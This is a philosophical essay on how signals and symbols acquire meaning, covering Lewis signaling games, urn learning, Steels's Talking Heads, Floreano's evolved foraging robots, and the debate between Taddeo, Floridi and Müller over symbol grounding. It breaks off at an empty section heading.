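One reason a population may fail to evolve a signaling system is that states are rarely equally likely. Suppose 90 percent of the predators are leopards, which receivers escape by climbing. Receivers who always climb then succeed 90 percent of the time without any information. If half the senders always call A and half always call B, a newcomer who climbs on A and hides on B will hide half the time and be right only half the time. Receivers who respond to the signals can therefore die out before enough senders match their signals to the predator. Some populations still reach a signaling system, but others stay in the pooling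 state, where signals carry no information and receivers always climb. This happens more often when the probabilities are more unequal.

A little mutation makes signaling more likely to evolve. If a small fraction of offspring choose a strategy at random, and senders and receivers mutate at the same rate, signaling again evolves from almost every starting point, as long as the probability of the more common state is below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable however unequal the probabilities are. Skyrms adds that unequal stakes can offset unequal probabilities. Ignoring a deadly predator is dangerous even if the predator is rare, which is also why it made sense for Papineau's monkeys to heed a call that was usually false.

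Signaling is also more likely to evolve if agents tend to meet others of their own type. On a scale from 0 (meetings are random) to 1 (agents meet only their own type), a value of about 0.45 is enough to make even the most persistent pooling population unstable when the two states have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. In nature, living among relatives could create this tendency.

A different obstacle appears when snakes and a third call, C, are added, even if all three predators are equally likely. A population can settle into using A for both leopards and eagles, while some senders use B for snakes and others use C. Receivers take both B and C to mean snakes, and when they hear A, some climb and some hide. The players succeed two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third by chance. Reserving B for eagles could improve on this, but a sender who tries it does worse at first because receivers still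 respond as if to snakes. In simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, 4.7 percent of starting points led to partial communication of this kind and the rest to perfect signaling.

These figures assume an infinite population. Huttegger and colleagues also simulated finite populations, where a good strategy can die out by chance. The table gives the share of runs with three states that ended in a signaling system, or close to one when mutation prevented a perfect one.

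| Senders and receivers (each) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

Mutation keeps populations from getting stuck, but it also adds noise. At a mutation rate of 5 percent, even the successful populations averaged a payoff of only about 0.9.

### Learning to signal by reinforcement

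Individuals can reach the same result within a lifetime by repeating what has worked. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analyze a model in which each player decides by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. After a state is chosen at random, the sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws a ball from that signal's urn and does the act on it. Both players return their balls to the urns they came from, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind.

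Argiento and colleagues prove that with two equally likely states, the proportion of successes approaches 1 with probability 1. When all urns start with one ball of each kind, the players are equally likely to arrive at either of the two codes. The players need only a record of past successes and a way to tell whether the latest act succeeded. They don't need to know that they are in a game or that another player exists.

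With more states, learners get stuck more often than evolving populations do. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the urn model for a million plays at a time and counted a run as a failure if fewer than 80 percent of its plays succeeded. By this measure, 9.6 percent of runs failed with three states, 21.9 percent with four and 59.4 percent with eight. Longer runs helped little, since 19 of 100 runs with four states still failed after a hundred million plays.

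Small changes to the learning rule can greatly change the success rate. With four states, 78.1 percent of runs succeeded under the original rule, 99.2 percent when players also removed one ball after each failure, and 76.0 percent when they removed two. Extra signals also reduced failures in a smaller set of runs with three states, from 12 percent with three signals to 1.5 percent with four and zero with five.

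Barrett observes that every run with equally likely states did better than chance, and conjectures that some more or less efficient language always evolves if there are enough signals. But when three states had probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, none of 100 runs reached a signaling system, and 37 settled at a success rate of 0.8. A receiver could achieve the same rate by ignoring the signals and always performing the act that suits the most common state.

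### From information to error

A signal carries information about a state if receiving it changes the probability of that state. At the start of the urn model, neither signal carries any information. In a perfect system with two equally likely predators, hearing A raises the probability of a leopard from ½ to 1, which is one bit of information. In the partial system for leopards, eagles and snakes, call A raises the probabilities of a leopard and an eagle from ⅓ to ½ each and rules out a snake, while B and C each raise the probability of a snake from ⅓ to 1. A call in this system carries about 0.92 bits on average, compared with 1.58 in a perfect system for three predators.

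In this precise sense, signals that start out meaningless come to carry information. But like Dretske's indication, this kind of information can't be false.

Teleosemantics can supply the missing standard, and the models give it a mechanism. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* points out that Millikan already described the coordination of producers and consumers in 1984, but with no formal model and little attention to information. On Millikan's theory, an A call at an eagle is a mistake in a population that evolved to use A for leopards, just as a slap at a log is a mistake among the beavers.

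The models do not settle whether a signal describes a state or directs an act. In a perfect system, A goes with exactly one state and exactly one act, so it could equally mean "there is a leopard" or "climb". Millikan accepts that many simple signals do both, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations. This seems the natural reading here, because nothing in the game separates describing the world from directing behavior.

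### Robots that agree on words

In these models, the modeler gives the monkeys their list of states. Luc Steels, a computer scientist in Brussels and Paris, wanted agents to form their own categories as well as their own words. His Talking Heads experiment first ran in public in the summer of 1999. Software agents took turns controlling pairs of steerable cameras that faced a whiteboard with colored shapes on it. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes the agents and their language games in detail.

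In the main game, the guessing game, the speaker picks an object as the topic and looks for a category that distinguishes it from the other objects in view. Its categories come from dividing sensory scales, such as height or brightness, into halves, quarters and so on, and it makes new divisions when the existing ones fail. It then says the word it associates most strongly with the category, or makes one up from random syllables if it has none. The hearer looks up the word, works out which object fits, and points its camera at that object. If this is the topic, the game succeeds. If not, the speaker points to the topic. A hearer that doesn't know the word then guesses a category that would distinguish the topic and stores it with the word.

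Each agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every pairing of a word with a meaning. After a success, both agents raise the score of the pairing they used by 0.1. The speaker lowers its scores for other words with the same meaning, and the hearer lowers its scores for other meanings of the same word. After a failure, both lower the score of the pairing they used. Words that succeed are therefore used more, which gives them more chances to succeed. In one simulation, agents used both *faluleru* and *notabefe* for "dark" until *faluleru* happened to get ahead and became dominant.

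Steels, Kaplan and colleagues report in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning* that the agents played 400,000 games in four months. The population grew to nearly 2,000 agents, which created 8,000 words and 500 concepts. Their core vocabulary had about 100 words, for concepts such as "left", "green" and "large". The system was not completely closed, because members of the public could teach words to agents over the internet.

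The history of the word *bozopite* resembles Fodor's puzzle about flies and small dark moving things. Some agents took it to mean "large in area" and others "wide". Large objects are usually wide, so the two groups mostly understood each other. When the agents encountered enough tall, narrow objects, the two meanings led to different guesses, and one replaced the other. Fodor's case is harder because the two properties always occur together. The agents also had an advantage over the frog because their designers had given them separate measurements of area and width.

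Steels and colleagues found that the agents needed feedback to form a common vocabulary, but not a shared set of concepts at the start, central control, or any model of one another's minds. If pointing was too unreliable, no common vocabulary formed, though an established one could survive bad pointing. Agents that merely learned which words and meanings went together, without testing whether their use of them succeeded, had no pressure to converge on an efficient code. Proposals to derive meaning from a rule like Hebb's, which has no term for success, may face the same problem.

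Steels acknowledges that the games assume agents that want to communicate, and his team programmed the shared goals and the rules of interaction directly. The philosopher Vincent Müller later criticized Steels's approach, partly over the role of such goals. Steels replies in the book that one could embed the game in a setting where survival depends on communication.

### Robots that evolve signals

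In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved colonies of ten simulated foraging robots in an arena three meters square, with a food source and a poison source that both gave off red light. A robot could tell which was which only when it was on top of one, by sensing whether the paper underneath was gray or black. Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty in itself, but only eight robots could fit at the food, so a robot that attracted others there could lose its place.

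A network of ten inputs and three outputs controlled each robot's two tracks and its light. The robot's genome specified the strengths of the 30 connections, which began as random numbers. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. For 500 generations, the genomes that did best went on to the next generation with some mutation and mixing.

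Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Selection favored either the best 20 percent of individual robots or all members of the best 20 percent of colonies. For each of the four combinations, the team evolved 20 separate populations of 100 colonies and compared them with populations whose blue lights didn't work.

Two signaling systems evolved among clones under colony selection. In 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up mainly near the food, and blue light attracted them. In the other eight, robots lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of these populations blue light repelled them. Signaling at the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197. Yet no population switched systems in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed only its signaling or only its response would have ruined the communication. This resembles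 the trap in Lewis's game with three states, where players have to do worse before they can do better.

Working lights also improved performance among clones under individual selection and among unrelated robots under colony selection. They reduced it only when unrelated robots competed as individuals. These robots tended to light up far from the food, but blue light still attracted them in 17 of the 20 populations. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots at first flashed at random, and because they gathered around the food, there was more blue light there and approaching it was advantageous. Once most robots approached blue light, a robot benefited from flashing elsewhere to draw competitors away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which is consistent with this explanation.

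Whether the misleading flashes are false statements that food is near depends on the theory of content. If content depends only on why the consumer responds as it does, the flashes mean that food is near, and they are false. Papineau's version requires the producer to have the function of helping the consumer. On the suggested history, no robot's ancestors had been selected for flashing at food, so the flashes never had that function. The early flashes were then a useful clue with no more content than smoke, and the later ones exploited the other robots' response to that clue.

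### What the experimenters supplied

Each of these systems starts with a standard of success. Lewis's table specifies in advance which act is right in each state and gives both players the same interest in it. That shared interest mattered for the robots, which communicated usefully when the rules of selection or their kinship aligned their interests and misled one another when neither did. An urn learner must be able to tell whether it has won. The VUB AI Lab's *The Guessing Game* states that both players in that game get points when the hearer picks the right object.

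The gray paper counts as food only because the program adds a point when a robot stands on it. If the programmer had reversed the scoring, the robots would have evolved to seek the black paper, and a light that attracted others to it would have counted as a food signal. This is much like moving Dennett's coin device to Panama. A critic can therefore argue that any meaning the blue light has comes from the experimenters' purposes.

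The experimenters set the standard of success, but each population's history determined what the light came to indicate. Their scoring rule didn't refer to blue light, and under the same rule some populations evolved a signal for food and others a signal for poison. Lewis's payoff table likewise assigns the same payoff to both codes.

The robots don't need to represent the standard either. The score determines which genomes continue, but it is never an input to a robot's network, and a robot's connections don't change while it forages. No robot has a state that stands for getting a high score or for informing the others. The same is true of the monkeys in the replicator model, whose strategies are only fixed responses. Steels's agents are a weaker example, because the designers wrote the aim of the game into the agents' programs.

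The models therefore explain how a signal can come to be right or wrong, given that acts already succeed or fail. An A call is wrong when an eagle comes because it leads the hearer to climb, and climbing is wrong then because of its number in the table. Nobody assigns that number in a wild population, where it summarizes how many offspring monkeys leave if they climb when an eagle comes. The models don't settle whether leaving fewer offspring is already a kind of failure.

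## The 2007 proposal to ground an artificial agent's symbols without goals

In all of these experiments, people decided what would count as success before any signal had a meaning. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi tried to do without that decision. They describe a robot that attaches symbols to its own actions, and they argue that the symbols acquire their first meanings without reference to any goal. "Praxical" is their word for practical activity through which an agent picks up information about its surroundings.

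### Harnad's problem

The proposal addresses the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how a system's symbols can have meaning for the system itself, without an outside interpreter. Harnad introduced it with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters that the rules prescribe. The answers may convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands none of it. Computers also manipulate symbols by their shapes, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

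A related example is someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries. The shape of a character doesn't help, because the connection between a word and what it stands for is arbitrary. The symbols in a computer seem to be in the same position, and whatever meaning they have is, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". This is derived content, and the problem is how the symbols could have original content. A table that matched every symbol with a picture would not solve the problem, because someone other than the computer would have done the matching.

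### The zero semantic commitment condition

*Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, which Taddeo and Floridi published two years before their own proposal, reviews eight attempts from the previous fifteen years. They judge each by the zero semantic commitment condition, or Z condition. It rules out innatism, where the builder installs something in the agent that already has meaning, and externalism, where someone who already understands the symbols supplies their meanings later. The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, provided none of these is already semantic. The reasoning is the same as in Dretske's comparison with a recipe for candy. A method that breaks the condition may produce a useful robot, but it does not explain how the robot could develop meanings by itself. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that all eight attempts break it.

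The first is Harnad's own proposal that neural networks could turn sensory signals into internal images, find the features shared by images of the same kind of thing, and name whatever has those features. A separate symbol system would then combine the names. Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot with a camera that is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal" in this way. If its network learns under supervision, a person selects the training images and corrects the errors, so the category comes from that person. If the network learns without supervision, it still needs built-in biases and feature detectors to find one grouping rather than another, and someone has to check whether its groupings make sense. The robot also cannot use an image of one white horse to stand for all horses, since nothing determines that the image stands for horses rather than white things.

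In a later simulation, Harnad worked with Angelo Cangelosi and Alberto Greco on a small network that received images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles. It learned to sort the shapes, then to name them, and finally to connect those names with new words such as "symmetric". This last step linked the new words to the images without further training on images. But a trainer who already knew the right categories and names had taught the network to sort and name the shapes.

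Ron Sun's 2000 proposal relies openly on goals. Sun's agent learns by trial and error which actions help it achieve its goals, then extracts explicit rules from what worked. It represents objects by what it can use them for. The program CLARION implements this with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from rewards for good choices and penalties for bad ones. The programmer defines the task, the goal and the rewards, so Taddeo and Floridi say the breach "could not be more explicit". Sun suggested that agents might instead evolve the ability to direct themselves at objects. Taddeo and Floridi reply that in artificial evolution the programmer still chooses the kinds of agents, their environment and the fitness formula.

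The Z condition, as stated, forbids only meanings. Sun's programmer supplies a goal, but in practice Taddeo and Floridi treat a goal from outside as a breach too. Their own solution therefore has to avoid borrowed goals as well as borrowed meanings.

Another attempt used Kismet, a robot head built at MIT with drives it had to keep within bounds. To teach it the word "green", a trainer shows it a green object while saying the word, then hides the object and brings it back only if Kismet looks for it and makes a sound like the word. The trainer has already decided what "green" stands for, and Kismet's designers built in its drives and its capacity for simple vocal requests. Taddeo and Floridi add that Kismet has no representations of categories. If it later saw several green things, it would apply the word only to the one used in training, as if "green" were that object's proper name.

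The other five proposals came from Mayo, Davidsson, Vogt, Rosenstein and Cohen, and Billard and Dautenhahn.

| Proposal | How symbols were to get their meaning | What came from outside, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo, 2003 | The agent sorts its data into categories that help it with particular tasks | The tasks, and with them the criteria for sorting |
| Davidsson, 1995 | The agent learns to recognize kinds of objects from observations or examples | Descriptions or labeled examples that a person selects |
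| Vogt, 2002 | Two robots agree on names for what they see by playing the guessing game | An interpreter for the robots' signs, which must have meaning before the game starts |
| Rosenstein and Cohen, 1998 | A robot plots its distance from an object over time and groups similar plots, such as those of a chase or an escape | The coordinate system and the conventions for plotting |
| Billard and Dautenhahn, 1999 | Eight robots learn words by imitating a ninth | The ninth robot's complete vocabulary |

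The verdict is convincing where a teacher already knows the language, as in the last row, but weaker for a network that learns without supervision. The condition allows perceptual resources, and a built-in feature detector could count as one. Also, checking a finished network does not change what it has learned.

The review ends by saying that a solution should start from sensing and movement, let higher-level symbols and lower-level activity adjust to each other, and include some ability to represent, categorize and communicate. All these abilities should evolve, and none may violate the Z condition.

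### Meaning from action

Taddeo and Floridi's 2007 proposal, which they call action-based semantics, starts with the agent's actions. When a robot turns left, its machinery enters a certain internal state simply because it is turning left. In this theory, that state is the first meaning of whatever symbol the robot attaches to it, and through the state the symbol also names the action.

Those two descriptions are not equivalent. A symbol that a robot stores with a state might be about the state, about the turn that caused the state, or about nothing. Taddeo and Floridi say that the symbol means the state and names the action, and they take the state and the action to be causally connected.

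The 2007 proposal starts with action because the state that an action produces requires no interpretation. A robot that turns left enters the resulting state without having to decide anything about categories. To form a category from camera images, however, an agent has to treat some differences as important and ignore others, and the earlier proposals needed help with this step.

The purpose of the turn doesn't affect the symbol's meaning either. Whether the robot turns left to avoid an obstacle, to catch something, at random or by mistake, it is in the same state, and its symbol becomes attached to turning left, not to avoiding the obstacle. In teleosemantics, by contrast, the meaning of the frog's state X depends on X's function.

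Taddeo and Floridi accept that agents usually act to achieve some goal, but argue that behavior can be directed at a goal without involving any meaning. Snow buttercups and sunflowers, for example, can turn to follow the sun without representing it, because they turn when certain cells pump potassium ions into nearby tissues and change the pressure there.

Taddeo and Floridi distinguish action-based semantics from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, though the two may sound alike. In Wittgenstein's example, a builder calls out "slab" and a co-worker brings one. The word has its meaning because of its role in this shared activity, which depends on training, agreement and the builder's purpose in calling. If action-based semantics worked like this, it would breach the Z condition, because it would assume speakers who already understand one another. They say their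 robot pairs its first symbols with its own states without regard to what any other agent does. It needs no training or agreement at this point, and the pairing doesn't have to succeed at anything.

### The two-machine agent

The robot consists of two connected machines. Machine 1 senses the surroundings and moves around in them. Machine 2 receives Machine 1's internal states and produces symbols, but does not act on the surroundings. The design comes from metaprogramming, in which one level of a program operates on the states of another.

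When Machine 1 has an interaction e with the environment, it goes into a state S = f(e). An interaction can be an action or something that the sensors detect. Machine 1 passes S to Machine 2, which registers it less precisely, takes a symbol from its stock, and stores the symbol with the state. If g stands for everything that Machine 2 does to get from a state to a symbol, then

symbol = g(S) = g(f(e)).

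Taddeo and Floridi describe a robot called FOTOC that moves around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. Its Machine 1 enters one state in all dark places, however dark they are, and another in all light places. If Machine 1 can't register angles, left turns of 15 and 30 degrees also produce a single state. Machine 2 may be even less precise and not distinguish left turns from right turns. The table shows these cases, using made-up letters as the symbols and assuming that Machine 2 can distinguish light from dark.

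| Interaction, e | Machine 1's state, f(e) | What Machine 2 registers | Symbol, g(f(e)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left by 15° | S-left | Turn | K |
| Turns left by 30° | S-left | Turn | K |
| Turns right | S-right | Turn | K |
| Keeps its direction | S-maintain | No turn | M |
| Enters a dark place | S-dark | Dark | P |
| Enters a light place | S-light | Light | R |

The words in the table are an observer's. The robot has only states that it can or can't tell apart. What each machine can distinguish, which Taddeo and Floridi call its level of abstraction, depends on its hardware. They compare this with a plant that turns toward the sun in response to blue light. The plant stops turning behind a red filter, which blocks blue light, but not behind a blue one. Its cells simply respond to some light and not to other light, though an observer might say that the plant picks out blue.

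Since K goes with every turn, Taddeo and Floridi treat it as a general symbol that means something like "turning". Machine 2 doesn't have to decide that left and right turns belong together, because it can't tell them apart. This avoids the problem Taddeo and Floridi found in Harnad's account of categories, but the generalization is very limited, since a thermometer marked only every ten degrees groups temperatures in the same way.

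The choice of symbol is arbitrary, since nothing about K suits it to turning. But it is not random, because robots of the same type will choose similar symbols for similar states. In the finished design, Machine 2 never takes the same symbol from its stock twice. Under the storing rule, it records each symbol together with its state. Under the performing rule, it checks its memory before choosing a symbol. If it finds the current state there, or one it can't distinguish from the current state, it reuses the old symbol.

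Taddeo and Floridi consider whether any of these steps already relies on meaning. They argue that attaching a symbol is a purely mechanical step from input to output. Storing needs no standard of relevance, because Machine 2 records pairs regardless of their content instead of keeping only the useful ones. The performing rule is harder to defend, because a robot that always uses the right symbol seems to know how to use its symbols correctly. They therefore try to show that a population of robots could acquire this rule.

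### How pairings become stable

The first generation of robots has a simpler Machine 2, which may attach several symbols to one state or one symbol to several states. A robot might use K for one left turn and M for the next. Over time, some pairings occur more often than others, and Hebb's rule strengthens them, making them more common still. For example, a robot that has used K for six left turns and M for four is more likely to use K for the eleventh. Eventually it uses K nearly every time, as the performing rule requires.

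On this description, the robot merely acquires a habit, and a chance early majority determines which one. But Taddeo and Floridi also describe learning by Hebb's rule as a kind of reinforcement learning, in which the strength of a pairing depends on feedback from the environment about how efficient that pairing has been. Their version therefore has a measure of success, which the basic rule lacks.

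They anticipate the objection that this biases the robot from outside toward whatever is most rewarding, and so breaches the Z condition. They respond with an evolutionary scenario in which no programmer ranks the robots and no teacher trains them.

### Local selection

The scenario uses the Evolutionary Local Selection Algorithm (ELSA), which the computer scientist Filippo Menczer and others developed from simulations of animals in ecosystems. In *Efficient and Scalable Pareto Optimization by Evolutionary Local Selection Algorithms*, Menczer, Degeratu and Street report that ELSA did significantly better than other well-known evolutionary algorithms in three experiments.

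Many forms of artificial evolution rank the agents and breed from the best, as Floreano and colleagues did with their robots. ELSA has no ranking. Each agent has a store of energy, and whether it reproduces or dies depends on how its own store compares with fixed limits. Kim, Street and Menczer (2002), in *Evolutionary model selection in unsupervised learning*, explain the rules, which in outline are these:

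1. Each agent starts with energy θ/2, where θ is the amount it must exceed to reproduce.
2. Each round begins with a new supply of energy. The program divides it among niches, each of which corresponds to a score on some criterion, and niches with higher scores get more.
3. Each agent makes a slightly altered copy of itself. If the copy scores F, and P agents have that score, the agent takes F/P units of energy from the niche. If less than that is left, it takes what there is.
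4. The agent pays a fixed cost.
5. If the agent now has more than θ, the copy joins the population and the two share the energy equally. If it has less than zero, it dies. Otherwise it stays in the population without reproducing.

In *Feature Selection in Data Mining*, Kim, Street and Menczer set the cost to 0.2 and θ to 0.3, so each agent started with an energy of 0.15. To apply these numbers to FOTOC's relatives, suppose three robots score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 for how consistently they use their symbols, which is the only criterion. For simplicity, suppose also that copies score the same as their parents and no niche runs out of energy.

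In the first round, the most consistent robot is alone in its niche. It ends up with 0.15 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.75, which is more than 0.3, so it reproduces, leaving two robots with 0.375 each. In the second round these two share the niche, so each takes 0.4 and ends up with 0.575. Both reproduce, leaving four robots with 0.2875 each. From then on, each robot takes 0.8/4 = 0.2 per round, the same amount it uses.

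| Score | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 robot with 0.15 | 2 robots with 0.375 | 4 robots with 0.2875 | 4 robots with 0.2875 |
| 0.4 | 1 robot with 0.15 | 2 robots with 0.175 | 2 robots with 0.175 | 2 robots with 0.175 |
| 0.1 | 1 robot with 0.15 | 1 robot with 0.05 | None | None |

Consistent robots become common and very inconsistent ones die out, although the program never compares one robot's score with another's. Moderately consistent robots also survive, but might have disappeared if only the best had reproduced. The number of robots a niche can support is about F divided by the cost, which gives four in the first row and two in the second. Robots that move to a less crowded niche can therefore do well even if that niche has a lower score. The total energy supply also limits the population. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues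 set the maximum at 1,000 agents, so 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 units of energy entered in each round.

Taddeo and Floridi suppose that in some niches the supply of energy favors robots that follow some form of Hebb's rule. Robots that form stable pairings will thrive there, like the consistent robots in the example. No teacher corrects them, and they adapt to whatever bias their surroundings have. Taddeo and Floridi also welcome the variety that ELSA preserves, because it would allow different groups of robots to ground their symbols differently.

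ELSA does not rank its agents, but it still applies a standard to them. Kim and colleagues used it to choose which facts about people best predict who will buy insurance for a recreational vehicle. Each agent was a selection of these facts, and it collected energy for predicting well and for using few of them. With seven facts, the method helped to pick out 800 of 4,000 people, of whom 15 percent were buyers, compared with 13.6 percent for a more traditional method. But Kim and colleagues chose both criteria, just as they chose θ and the cost.

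A simulation of FOTOC's relatives would likewise need somebody to decide which behavior earns energy. This looks much like the fitness formula that Taddeo and Floridi counted against Sun in their review. They could reply that they are describing what a natural environment might do and using ELSA only to illustrate it. Their 2007 claim is also modest. They report no simulation of the robots, and they say it is enough for their purposes that robots could learn the performing rule this way, whether or not the method is practical or resembles anything in biology.

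### Shared symbols

So far each robot has its own symbols. Taddeo and Floridi also want robots to share them, partly to avoid what Wittgenstein called a private language, one that only a single speaker could understand. They imagine a population of robots that feed and hide from three kinds of predators. Some robots form only specific symbols, with a different one for the state that each predator causes. Others form only general symbols and use one for all three states.

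These robots play a version of Steels's guessing game. A speaker sends a symbol associated with one of its own states, and the hearer either opens its mouth to feed or hides. A hearer that acts correctly is more likely to survive and reproduce. It also gets positive feedback and learns, through a rule like Hebb's, to associate the speaker's symbol with the state that its own action produced. Its memory then holds both its original symbol for that state and the speaker's. Over many games and generations, the most useful symbols recur most often, and the whole population comes to share them.

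Sharing is also meant to prevent meanings from becoming too general. A robot that can't distinguish left from right lacks the meaning "turning left", and if its Machine 2 were even coarser, it might have only "moving". A robot of the specific type can learn a general symbol by attaching that symbol to its state for any one of the three predators. When robots of both types exchange symbols, Taddeo and Floridi expect natural selection to produce the balance between general and specific meanings that best helps the robots survive.

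Success and usefulness matter in these games, as they do in Wittgenstein's example of the builder. Taddeo and Floridi answer that the symbols have meanings before the first game. The robots come to share symbols but not meanings, because each robot connects a shared symbol with its own states.

### Why they call the process free of teleology

The claim that the process is "teleologically free" applies to the first step, in which a robot's action produces a state that receives a symbol. Taddeo and Floridi argue that this step does not depend on purposes because the same action produces the same state whatever the action is for. The action need not succeed or even have an aim, and no one has to agree to the pairing of state and symbol. Success becomes important later, when robots learn to use their symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi rely on local selection at this stage to supply a bias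 that no robot has to represent or want.

If having goals means having desires, the robots clearly have no goals. Their builder also assigns no meaning to K or M. The first pairings even seem to meet the most demanding condition, since no standard makes them right or wrong. But without such a standard, they can't be cases of misrepresentation. A robot that uses K for a left turn today and M for one tomorrow is inconsistent, but neither use is a mistake. Taddeo and Floridi acknowledge that their semantics is minimal and does not involve truth. Right and wrong use become clearly different only later, when a robot that opens its mouth on hearing the symbol for a predator is less likely to survive than one that hides.

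## Critics of the 2007 proposal: no meaning without goals, 2009 to 2015

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that Taddeo and Floridi's proposal fails whether or not the robot has goals, because the robot's symbols mean nothing without goals, but a robot with goals violates the Z condition.

### The dilemma

Müller works from Floridi's 2011 book *The Philosophy of Information*, which reuses the two earlier papers. The 2007 article calls the robot's internal states the first "meanings" of its symbols, while the book calls them "proto-meanings". Müller complains that the book then slides from proto-meanings to meanings. The argument against it has three premises:

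1. A symbol has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it.
2. There is a right and a wrong way to use it only if something counts as success or failure.
3. Something counts as success or failure only for a system that has goals.

It follows that a robot without goals has no meaningful symbols. Taddeo and Floridi had used sunflowers to show that movement toward a goal doesn't require meaning, and Müller uses the same example against them. If nothing the robot does is better or worse than anything else, it isn't trying to do anything, and its symbols mean nothing to it, just as the sun means nothing to a sunflower.

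If the robot has goals, they must be built in or come from outside. Müller argues that either would violate the Z condition as Taddeo and Floridi apply it to other systems. They criticized Kismet and the robot of Rosenstein and Cohen because something built in made certain data worth attending to, and other systems because a teacher decided what counted as success. Müller agrees with these criticisms and thinks they also apply to Taddeo and Floridi's own robot.

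On this view, goals are necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Müller holds that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no meanings. Formal systems also have rules that a string of signs can follow or break, whether or not the signs mean anything. This leaves a gap in the dilemma. The Z condition as written forbids only meanings, so an agent born with a plant's goals and no meanings would satisfy it. Only the stricter rule that Taddeo and Floridi applied to their rivals excludes such an agent.

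A system's goal can also limit which symbols it can learn. Prem (1995), in *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology*, describes networks that were given a repeating series of distorted five-by-five-pixel pictures. One network sorted the pictures without a teacher and then learned a label for each group. Prem trained another network, by correcting its errors, to tell apart two appearances of the same picture in a series, and then tried to attach labels to that network's internal states. With only a few categories available, labels for the network's outputs worked but labels for the pictures no longer did, because the states had come to reflect the task rather than the pictures.

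The experiment gives the dilemma only limited support. The network that sorted pictures had no task, but it still formed groups that could be labeled. However, a person chose the labels, so the experiment isn't an example of meaning without goals either.

### Goals or desires

Müller had argued earlier that meaning requires more than goals. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) examines the theory that the mind is a digital computer. If the computer's symbols already have meaning, people must be born with meaningful symbols. If they don't, the computer has to acquire meanings without desire, belief or attention, since all of these already involve meaning. Müller argues that this is impossible.

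The difficulty is that a symbol has too many causes. A person's uses of the word "gold" have causal links to the metal, but also to jewelers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Müller, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, holds that the word picks out the metal partly because the speaker wants to refer to that metal. A computer has no wants or knowledge, so it is in a worse position than the person in Searle's Chinese Room, who wants to learn Chinese and knows that it is a language. The same problem arises for the robot FOTOC. A left turn involves a current in the motor, a change in the light and a change of direction, and K has causal links to all three.

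This argument would prevent any creature from acquiring its first meaningful state, because a desire to refer to gold is already about gold. Müller suggests that people and animals have something that is not computational, perhaps desire itself, but this doesn't explain how a desire comes to be about anything. Teleosemantics picks out one cause among many, as with the beaver's tail slap, without appealing to desires. The 2015 argument is stronger because it requires only goals, which even a plant can have.

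### Success to whom?

Müller makes a similar charge against Steels, who declared in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. Steels's robots agree on words without human help once an experiment starts, but the programmers define communicative success and choose the settings that produce it. Müller asks, "'Success' to whom?" The robots reproduce part of what language does, but Müller compares them to a model of lactation, which "does not produce milk".

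The comparison with milk is less convincing than the question. Simulated milk feeds nobody, but a simulated calculation still gives the right sum, and it is not obvious whether meaning is more like the milk or the calculation. The robots' words do direct real cameras to real shapes, but the robots have nothing to lose when a game fails. Müller mentions a related view, held by Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, that such machines have no precarious life of their own.

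Müller lists five problems that people call grounding problems and considers only two solvable, though not by philosophers. One is how a species could develop meaning, and the other is how to make a system with meaning out of a computer with sensors and motors. The demand for meaningful symbols in a system with no goals, innate or external, is not one of the two.

Müller then borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between the hard and easy problems of consciousness and applies it to grounding. The hard problem of grounding is how physics gives rise to meaning. Müller thinks this problem includes the problem of consciousness, because the experience of understanding is part of what people call understanding. The easy problem is how to explain and reproduce the behavior and function of meaning in artificial agents. Müller considers only the easy problem urgent and recommends using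 the best available cognitive science to solve it.

Li and Mao (2022), in *The Difficulties in Symbol Grounding Problem and the Direction for Solving It*, object to this division. They argue that anything about consciousness that current theories can't explain can count as hard, so a grounding problem tied to consciousness may never have a solution. They also quote a 2015 review that credits Müller, among others, with showing that the problem is unsolvable. The review overstates Müller's position, which leaves two versions of the problem open.

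Neither of Müller's problems quite matches the question of how content begins. The hard problem is based on the assumption that understanding requires experience, but a frog might mistake a pellet for a fly without experiencing anything. Solving the easy problem still requires a standard of success, because reproducing the function of meaning includes reproducing the difference between correct and incorrect use. An engineer can supply that standard and might build a useful robot, but this would not explain how a standard could arise where there was none.

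### Symbols that are never wrong

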